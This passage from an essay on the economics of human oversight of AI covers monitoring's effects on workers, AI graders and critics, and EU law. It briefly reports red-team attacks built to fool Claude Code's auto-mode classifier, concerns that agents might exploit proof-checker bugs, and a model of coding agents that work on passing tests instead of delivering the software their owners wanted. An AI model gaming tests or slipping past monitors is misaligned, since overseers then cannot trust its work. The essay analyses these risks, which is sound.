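Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it wasn't. The factories they audited also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

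Some auditing firms worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one. They knew how to measure pollution, so a lack of skill doesn't explain their less truthful reports under the old one. But Duflo and colleagues simultaneously changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and who checked their readings, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed.

AI developers usually choose and pay the contractors who rate their models. A contractor that reports too many problems, or works too slowly, may fear losing the client. Paying contractors from a central fund could remove that fear, especially for safety checks that the public relies on. Rechecking their ratings would be harder than rechecking measurements in Gujarat, where a second team could put an instrument in the same chimney, because two competent lawyers may disagree about whether an AI's legal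 brief is sound.

### What monitoring does to effort

Control can make people less willing to work hard. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Falk and Kosfeld paired students in a game. One student played the worker and had 120 points. The other played the boss and received two points for each point the worker gave up. Before the worker decided how many to give up, the boss chose whether to trust the worker or require a minimum number of points.

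With a minimum of 10 points, workers gave up 17.5 on average when the boss imposed it and 23 when the boss chose not to. Many seem to have taken the minimum as a sign of distrust. But with a minimum of 20, workers gave up about 25 points when it was imposed and 17 when it was not, so the boss did better by imposing it. This was a brief game between strangers, and the boss set a minimum but did not watch anyone work. The minimum is more like a rule that overseers must spend at least a minute on each item than like a gold question.

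Evidence from real jobs is more mixed. *Monitoring Motivation and Management* describes an experiment that varied how closely a firm's employees were monitored during their usual work. Many behaved roughly like the "rational cheater" of economic theory, who cheats when the chance of getting caught is low. Many others didn't react to the change, and employees' responses were related to how well they felt their employer treated them. For employees who would be honest anyway, monitoring adds cost and perhaps resentment.

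Monitoring is more useful when pay encourages speed. *The Consequences of a Piece Rate on Quantity and Quality* (2013) followed two groups of data-entry workers, one monitored more closely than the other, as they moved from hourly pay to payment by the piece. The workers produced more after the change, and enough monitoring could improve the quality of their work. Annotators who earn a fixed amount per task have a similar reason to rush.

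### What monitoring does to turnover

One extra monitoring visit a week can be enough to make people leave. In *Money or Monitoring*, Cai, Luo and Wang (2025) randomly chose some production stations at a Chinese car factory for an extra weekly visit from a monitor. They separately gave some new recruits a one-off bonus of 1,600 yuan, about 16% of three months' pay.

*Money or Monitoring* found that monitoring raised the workers' evaluation scores from 81.3 to about 84.4, with signs of improvement in quality and safety. Monitoring also made them 12.5 percentage points less likely to still be at the factory at the end of the year, and those who left were no worse at their jobs than those who stayed. Workers offered the bonus worked longer hours and were 18.7 percentage points more likely to stay, but their work was no better.

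Cai and colleagues calculate that the extra monitoring cost the factory more than it gained, mainly because it had to replace workers who quit. This may not hold for AI oversight, where missing one error can cost thousands of dollars. The effect on quitting also seems large for such a small change, since stations already received about 11 visits a week of around five minutes each. Only 33 stations, averaging fewer than three workers each, got the extra visits, so the true effect could be much smaller.

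RFBerlin's *When Checklists Backfire* reports an experiment at a large German bakery chain that used more than 20 checklists in its shops. The chain dropped two of them in half of the shops, chosen at random. Sales in those shops rose by 2.7%, with no increase in measurable problems. Attrition fell by 35% among trained staff and managers but rose by 20% among untrained staff, who may have found the checklists helpful.

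The announcement also told staff that management trusted them, and that message may have caused some of the effect. Filling in a checklist also takes effort that a planted error doesn't require. Still, the difference between trained and untrained staff matters for AI oversight, because a doctor who checks an AI's treatment plans may resent the kind of step-by-step control that helps a new annotator.

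### The extra pay that monitored workers want

In *The Hidden Costs and Benefits of Monitoring in the Gig Economy* (2023), Chen Liang and co-authors used experiments to estimate how much extra pay workers wanted for accepting monitored jobs. They estimate that workers on Mechanical Turk wanted an average of $1.80 more an hour, about 37.5% of their average hourly wage. Workers on Prolific, a similar platform, wanted $1.60 more, or about 28.6%.

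It is hard to know how this applies to better-paid work. For an overseer on $20 an hour, a three-minute check costs an extra 9 cents if the overseer also wants $1.80 more an hour, or an extra 37.5 cents if the overseer wants 37.5% more. Someone with a higher income may care more about privacy, so the larger figure isn't absurd.

The more information an employer collected, the less willing people were to accept. Telling them about the monitoring helped only when there was little of it. Letting workers delete sensitive information didn't significantly reduce their concerns about intensive monitoring either. A better privacy notice probably won't persuade people to accept intensive monitoring.

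The car factory gives another rough estimate. A bonus worth 16% of pay kept 18.7 more workers in every 100, while monitoring caused 12.5 more in every 100 to leave. If the effect of a bonus is proportional to its size, a bonus of about 11% of pay would offset the departures caused by monitoring. Applicants might want more than this, because they may tolerate less than people who have already taken the job.

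*Money or Monitoring* cites an experiment in rural Malawi in which researchers hired day labourers to sort beans and closely inspected the work of some of them. Quality rose and output fell somewhat, but the inspected workers didn't ask for more pay. Recording a worker's screen, however, could intrude on their private life in a way that inspecting beans doesn't, because the recording might include messages from a doctor or a bank.

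### When monitoring helps honest workers

Careful overseers can benefit when their employer can identify them. Suppose half of a company's overseers are careful and half are careless, and the company can't tell them apart. A check is worth $2.20 on average, so the company won't pay anyone more than that. If gold questions identify the careful overseers, the company can afford to pay them up to $3.60 a check. It may not pay that much, but they would have some bargaining power.

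Monitoring can also help newcomers. On online labour platforms, clients tend to hire people who already have good reviews, which makes it hard to get a first job. Liang, Hong and Gu (2025), in *Monitoring and the Cold Start Problem in Digital Platforms*, find that monitoring reduces this problem. Clients who can watch the work have less need for reviews of the worker.

A log of hours can also protect a worker's pay. In Liang and co-authors' earlier experiments, women were more willing than men to accept monitored jobs, partly because they expected monitoring to protect their payment. This benefit depends on what the log counts. A log that counts reading and waiting as work can help someone claim a full day's wage, whereas Chris's tracker could cost him money when he stopped typing.

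### The complaints over Outlier and the Mercor suits

In October 2026, the privacy group noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* announced five complaints to European regulators about Scale AI's platform for freelance annotators. According to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, the complaints describe up to 19 trackers that record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. The research group DiPLab found that the resulting file could be turned into a video of the whole work session. Workers also had to send identity documents and video of their faces to an outside company, and noyb objects that these checks were repeated without explanation.

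Scale AI rejected the allegations the next day, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them (Popular AI, 2026, *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*). Regulators had not found any wrongdoing by early November. Even if the practices are legal, the experiments on disclosure suggest that they will deter some people from the work.

The American suits against Mercor concern what happens to such data afterwards. By late April 2026, at least seven class actions had followed the data breach mentioned earlier, according to *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data* (Bindley, 2026) in the Wall Street Journal. The suits allege that the breach exposed recorded job interviews, facial data and screenshots of contractors' computers. Plaintiffs also say that Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared the data with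 clients. Mercor said it strongly disputed the claims and called them speculative.

ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data* reports that, according to the complaint, the breach affected more than 40,000 people. It says the attackers got in through LiteLLM, a software tool that many companies use. A contractor could have followed every rule and still had private screenshots stolen because of a fault in someone else's program. Even if Mercor collected the screenshots to catch a few cheats, everyone whose screen it recorded shared that risk.

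Neither dispute proves that monitoring causes a shortage of overseers. Mercor kept growing after the suits, and people who need the money may accept almost any monitoring software on their computers. Specialists with other work are more likely to refuse. A practising doctor or lawyer may have patients' records or clients' documents open on the same machine, and so may be unable to allow screenshots at any wage. A buyer could test them with planted errors instead of monitoring their screens.

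## How much human checking firms need and buy

The company in the earlier example needs 200 overseers because people check 2% of its million AI actions a day and spend three minutes on each check. It could need fewer if people checked a smaller share of the actions or spent less time on each check. An AI model can grade output in place of a person, or point out likely errors so that a person's check takes less time. Software can send people only the doubtful cases. When the work is a mathematical proof, a computer can check every step.

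### AI models that grade other models

In 2022, Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, a training method that replaced many human ratings with AI ones. People wrote a list of principles, and a model criticised and rewrote its own answers to fit them. A model then picked the less harmful answer from each pair, and Anthropic used those choices for further training. People still rated answers for helpfulness.

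AI graders have since become routine. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) lists several popular public rankings that use AI judges to score open-ended answers. Companies also use graders to study how people use their products. When Anthropic compared real Claude Code sessions in 2026, a model scored each flagged session for harm from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. A second scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

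At ten minutes each, grading 10,000 sessions this way would take people about 1,700 hours. With an AI grader, their main job is to decide what deserves a 7 and check whether the grader applies the scale as they intended.

### Critics that shorten a check

An AI critic points out possible errors for a person to judge. In 2024, OpenAI trained a critic for computer code, CriticGPT, partly on bugs that people had planted and described. OpenAI reported that reviewers who used it did better than reviewers without it 60% of the time. In the Google DeepMind study described earlier, the gain was a modest four percentage points on the sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest.

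Critics have improved since then. In November 2026, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Alessandro Masullo had written it without AI. Torres (2026) reports in *No. 035*, an issue of a digest about AI in science, that readers using AI models pointed out problems within hours. At an hour a page, one person would have needed about six months to read it all. A critic is especially useful here because a single confirmed gap invalidates a proof, but if the critics had found nothing, somebody would still have had to read the 940 pages.

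How much time a critic saves also depends on the errors that people go on missing. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a reviewer who spends *r* minutes on an AI's draft. The chance that an error gets through is

*p*(*r*) = *p*∞ + (*p*₀ − *p*∞) × e^(−κ*r*)

Here *p*₀ is the chance of an error before anyone reads the draft, *p*∞ is the part of that chance that no amount of reading removes, and κ measures how fast the reviewer finds errors. If a missed error takes *R* minutes to fix later, the draft takes an average of *r* + *p*(*r*) × *R* minutes of human time.

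Suppose 20% of AI drafts contain an error, reading can't lower that share below 2%, and each missed error takes three hours to repair. If every five minutes of reading halves the remaining findable errors, the reviewer should read each draft for about 11 minutes, and reading and repairs together will average about 22 minutes per draft. A critic that doubles the reviewer's speed cuts the best reading time to about 8 minutes and the total to about 15. The total falls by about 30% rather than half because repairs still take time and faster reading makes it worth looking for more errors. If a person can do the task by hand in 12 minutes, the firm should not use the AI, even with the critic.

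This assumes that people keep reading the whole text. Some will look only at the passages the critic has marked, so the critic's marks will determine what they see.

### Sending only doubtful cases to people

Claude Code's auto mode, which blocked 89% of the planted commands in Anthropic's test, works in a similar way. A classifier model sorts actions into safe and risky and lets the safe ones go ahead. When it blocks one, Claude usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking for approval each time. At Gusto, which uses auto mode, the classifier blocked something in about 10% of sessions, so users had no blocked actions to rule on in the rest.

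Sorting cases first can also lead people to check the remaining ones more carefully. Suppose one in 1,000 of the company's actions is harmful, and its software passes 2% of all actions to people, including 90% of the harmful ones. About one in 22 of the actions people check is then harmful. In the simple pay model from earlier, the reward needed for half effort falls from $500 per correct output to about $11. People should also miss fewer errors, since they find common targets more easily than rare ones.

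But the other 10% of harmful actions never reach a person, so even perfect overseers would catch only 90%. To find out what the software misses, the company has to check some of the cases marked as safe or pay people to attack the software. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to try synthetic attacks on auto mode. The classifier missed 12% at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Those attacks were designed to fool the classifier, so neither figure is its miss rate in normal use.

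Firms often have a financial reason to keep people for the cases software can't settle. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, start from the fact that each further gain in an AI's accuracy costs more than the last. Suppose software can settle 95% of a firm's cases, people settle the rest at $1 each, and software that settles 99% would cost an extra $100,000 a year. A firm with a million cases a year would save $40,000 in wages by upgrading, so it should keep using people for those cases. A firm with ten million would save $400,000, so it should buy the better software.

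Li and colleagues estimate that American firms acting alone could profitably automate about 11% of the labour cost of tasks that involve computer vision, mostly by automating part of a task. The share is much larger if one supplier serves every firm and spreads the cost among them. Claude Code's classifier also comes from one supplier that serves many firms, which may be why Claude Code's users have so little left to approve.

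If there are too few people for the leftover cases, the queue makes them less careful. The company's overseers have 1,000 hours of checks to do each day and exactly 1,000 hours to do them in. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, where cases arrive at random, the company's queue would grow without limit. With 210 people the queue would be stable, but the average wait would be about six times as long as with 250. Overloaded reviewers in the model respond sensibly by letting more drafts through unread and spending less time on the others, which a manager could easily mistake for laziness.

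### When a computer checks the proof

Mechanical proof goes furthest in replacing human checking. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics, every definition and step is precise enough for a small program, the kernel, to check. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude. According to Torres, Alpöge published no ordinary paper because written versions came to more than 250,000 pages. At one page an hour, a mathematician would need about 125 years of full-time work to read them.

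*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, explains how the proof was certified in a day. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Several independent programs then checked every step, and two tools confirmed that the final theorem was the intended one.

People still had to check that the formal statement matched what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that the zeta function, which is closely tied to the primes, is zero only at points whose real part is one half, apart from known exceptions at the negative even numbers. If the formal statement omitted the exceptions, it would be false, and if it accidentally made every point an exception, it would be true but worthless. The kernel would still accept a proof of the worthless version.

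The statement came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, which describes the project that produced a formal statement, appeared in 2025, so nobody had to rely on one written to suit this proof. The paper also reports that the same definitions were used to prove an older theorem about primes, and such uses help reveal errors in the definitions.

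People also have to trust the checking programs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. Some users worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem, though Breitner had not seen one do so unasked. Lean's developers encouraged people to write more checkers, and there are now 36. Breitner wrote one that comes with a proof of its correctness.

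Willingness was no obstacle here because the Riemann hypothesis was the most famous open problem in mathematics, and people rushed to help without pay. A formal proof about payroll software would attract fewer volunteers, but it would need few. Someone would have to read the statement closely, which is harder than it sounds. For example, a firm might ask for proof that a program always returns a list of names in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, so the firm also has to require that every name it put in comes out.

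Most of the work that raters check can't be specified formally. Nobody can write down in Lean what makes a legal brief persuasive or a meeting summary fair, so firms have to choose between people and AI graders for this work.

### Graders that make the same mistakes

An AI grader is a poor replacement for a person if it makes the same mistakes as the model it grades. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking at random among the wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

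Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong, and its grader would get ten of those 20 wrong too. If both give the same wrong answer on 60% of those ten, the grader marks six wrong answers as correct. If their answers matched only by chance, it would mark about three as correct. Kim and colleagues found that graders gave inflated scores to models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. The graders scored more accurate models too low, because a grader marks a right answer as wrong when its own answer is wrong.

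Goel and colleagues measured how alike two models are with a score that, in its simplest form, is

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that each get 90% of four-option questions right would give the same answer about 81% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated. If they actually agree 91% of the time, their similarity is about 0.5. The full version of the measure also accounts for each model's confidence in its answers.

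Goel and colleagues then had nine AI judges mark other models' written answers without an answer key. One judge, a large Qwen model, passed 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a large Llama model. But on a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model had got 51% right and the smaller Qwen model 41%. All nine judges favoured models similar to themselves, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. Among 130 models, the more capable ones also made mistakes that were more alike.

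Adding more graders helps much less when they share blind spots. Suppose each grader misses 10% of errors. If their blind spots were unrelated, three graders would all miss the same error only once in 1,000 times. But if 5% of errors are invisible to every grader, all three would miss about 5%, and even a hundred graders would still miss 5%.

Both studies used mostly multiple-choice questions and tested models that are now old, so their exact figures are out of date. Today's models make fewer mistakes. Goel and colleagues point out that checking an answer can be easier than producing one, so a grader may catch errors it would have made itself. But if mistakes grow more alike as models improve, the few that remain could be the hardest for another model to catch.

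Human checkers are useful if they make different mistakes from the AI, but they may not. In Anthropic's test, auto mode allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. If their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have refused about 16. Blocking every command that either auto mode or the testers objected to would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. People rewarded for being careful might catch more, but a company shouldn't assume that a final human check will catch what the software missed.

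### Why graders need fresh human judgments

Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating a grader against known correct answers, separately for each model it grades. Where no answer key exists, people have to supply one. If they check 400 of the grader's verdicts and find 5% wrong, its true error rate is probably between 3% and 7%. At three minutes each, these checks take 20 hours whether the grader marks ten thousand answers or ten million, so human work doesn't have to grow with the volume of AI output.

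Human checking has to be repeated. If a shop shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, a grader that learned the old policy will keep approving answers that are now wrong. Ansari, Esposito and colleagues (2026) argue in *No Last Mile* that changes like this will keep people in work indefinitely. New models and tools can break old tests, users ask for new things, and companies and lawmakers change what counts as a good answer.

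Their model treats what an economy knows about making AI reliable as a stock that wears out. If *k* is the stock, δ the share lost each year, and *L* the labour that goes into evaluation, auditing and similar work, then

next year's *k* = (1 − δ) × *k* + η × *L*

where η is how much each worker adds. In the long run, workers add just enough to replace what is lost, so *k* = η*L*/δ. Firms hire people for this work until another worker is worth the same there as in ordinary production. The share of all labour that goes into it is then

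share = γδ ÷ (γδ + (1 − α)(*r* + δ))

Here γ is the percentage by which productivity rises when *k* rises by 1%, α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and *r* is the discount rate. With values from the middle of Ansari and colleagues' ranges (a γ of 0.05, a δ of 16.5%, an α of 0.365 and an *r* of 4%), the share is 6%. If only 2% of the stock wore out each year instead of 16.5%, the share would be 2.6%. In a workforce of 160 million, 6% would be 9.6 million people, nearly 50 times the 200,000 people who earned money from annotation in the United States in 2024.

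The 6% is not a reliable forecast, because nobody has measured γ or δ, and Ansari and colleagues chose the ranges themselves. They also mention "our platform data", which suggests a commercial interest in lasting demand for this work. But the reason for expecting some lasting demand is sound as long as standards keep changing and only people can say what the new standards are.

The model builds in that last condition by letting only human labour renew the stock. If AI graders could read the shop's new refund policy and update themselves, much of this work would disappear. Better tools for people would not reduce employment in the model, because the productivity term η cancels out of the share. An AI critic that makes each worker ten times as productive leaves the same number of people maintaining a stock ten times as large, though it is doubtful that firms would want that much.

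The model also leaves out reluctance, because it assumes workers move freely between checking and any other work at the same wage. If people wanted 37.5% more pay to do checking, the premium that monitored workers on Mechanical Turk asked for, the same calculation would give a share of about 4.4% instead of 6%. Firms would buy less checking because it would cost more.

### Whether firms buy too little checking

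A firm buys too little checking when its errors mostly harm other people. The company in the earlier example, for instance, bore only $500 of each $5,000 loss. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (2026) applies this to sellers who use AI and can pay to verify what it tells buyers. A seller adds verification until any more would cost it more than it earns. This is too little because verification also helps buyers, who spend less on inspection and make fewer mistakes, and may help other sellers by increasing trust.

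Suppose checking another 1% of a seller's claims costs $100. The extra checking brings the seller $80, saves buyers $50, and is worth $10 to other sellers. Its total benefit is $140, but the seller won't pay for it unless buyers contribute at least $20. If checking instead harmed buyers and other sellers on balance, the seller would buy too much of it.

Firms can also buy too much checking for a less obvious reason. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements paper, models firms whose AI agents use some of their computing capacity for the wrong thing. A coding agent, for example, might work on passing tests without delivering the software its owner wanted. Owners can pay for verification, such as hidden tests, which makes such misdirected work less rewarding for the agent.

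Each owner expects verification to pay off at today's wages. But when every firm verifies more, AI agents do more useful work, firms compete for the people who work alongside the agents, and wages rise. Higher wages make the agents' useful work less profitable. The agents in the model care partly about profit, so they shift back towards the wrong task, and owners get less from verification than they paid for.

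This changes if misused capacity also raises the risk of a loss that hits every firm, such as a widespread outage. Owners don't account for how much their agents add to that risk. More verification then has both a benefit and a cost that owners ignore, and either can be larger.

| What firms do together | No shared risk | Misused capacity raises a shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Verify slightly more, with the same AI capacity | People are worse off | People may be better or worse off |
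| Move a little spending from AI capacity to verification | No change | People are better off |

Moving money from AI capacity to verification works because it lowers the shared risk while keeping useful output about the same at first. Firms have less capacity, but their agents waste less of it. The lower risk then encourages agents to do more useful work.

These results hold for small changes from the amounts of capacity and verification that owners would choose for themselves, when agents are misusing some capacity. The feedback from risk to misuse must also die out. For example, if one extra unit of misuse raises the risk enough to cause another 0.2 units, which cause another 0.04, and so on, the total settles at 1.25 units. If each round were larger than the last, the results would no longer apply.

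No one knows how much the shared risk matters in practice. Pinter asked four AI models to guess plausible values, and their central answers implied that agents misuse 1% to 7% of capacity and that the yearly chance of a shared loss is 0.1% to 1.3%. Pinter's model treats verification as something owners pay for, whether software or people do it. If people did the checking, more verification would take workers away from production and push wages up further, and firms might not find enough people willing to do it carefully.

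The paper therefore only weakly supports the view that firms should hire more human checkers. It better supports the view that firms should spend slightly less on running more agents and slightly more on checking the ones they have.

### What European law requires

A law can make firms employ overseers they would not otherwise employ. The European Union's AI Act requires human overseers for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. Most chatbot rating and coding falls outside this group.

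Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine too much), interpret the system's output, override it and stop the system. For systems that identify people from their faces or other biometric data, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

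Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

Under the Act's original timetable, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Firms can find the date that applies to them in the current consolidated text of the Act.

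Neither article sets overseers' pay, a minimum time per case or a maximum workload. "Necessary support" could be read to include enough time, but Article 26 also leaves organisations free to organise their own resources for oversight. Suppose a recruitment firm gives one trained employee the authority to overrule its AI and 600 applications to review in an eight-hour day, which leaves 48 seconds for each. The firm could show an inspector the employee's training certificate and job description even if the employee were approving nearly all of the AI's decisions without reading the applications.

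The law therefore deals mainly with capability and authority. It creates demand for overseers, but an employer can meet much of that demand on paper without creating a job that people would do carefully. An inspector could test whether an employee is checking carefully by planting a few wrong recommendations among the 600 and counting how many the employee overrules.
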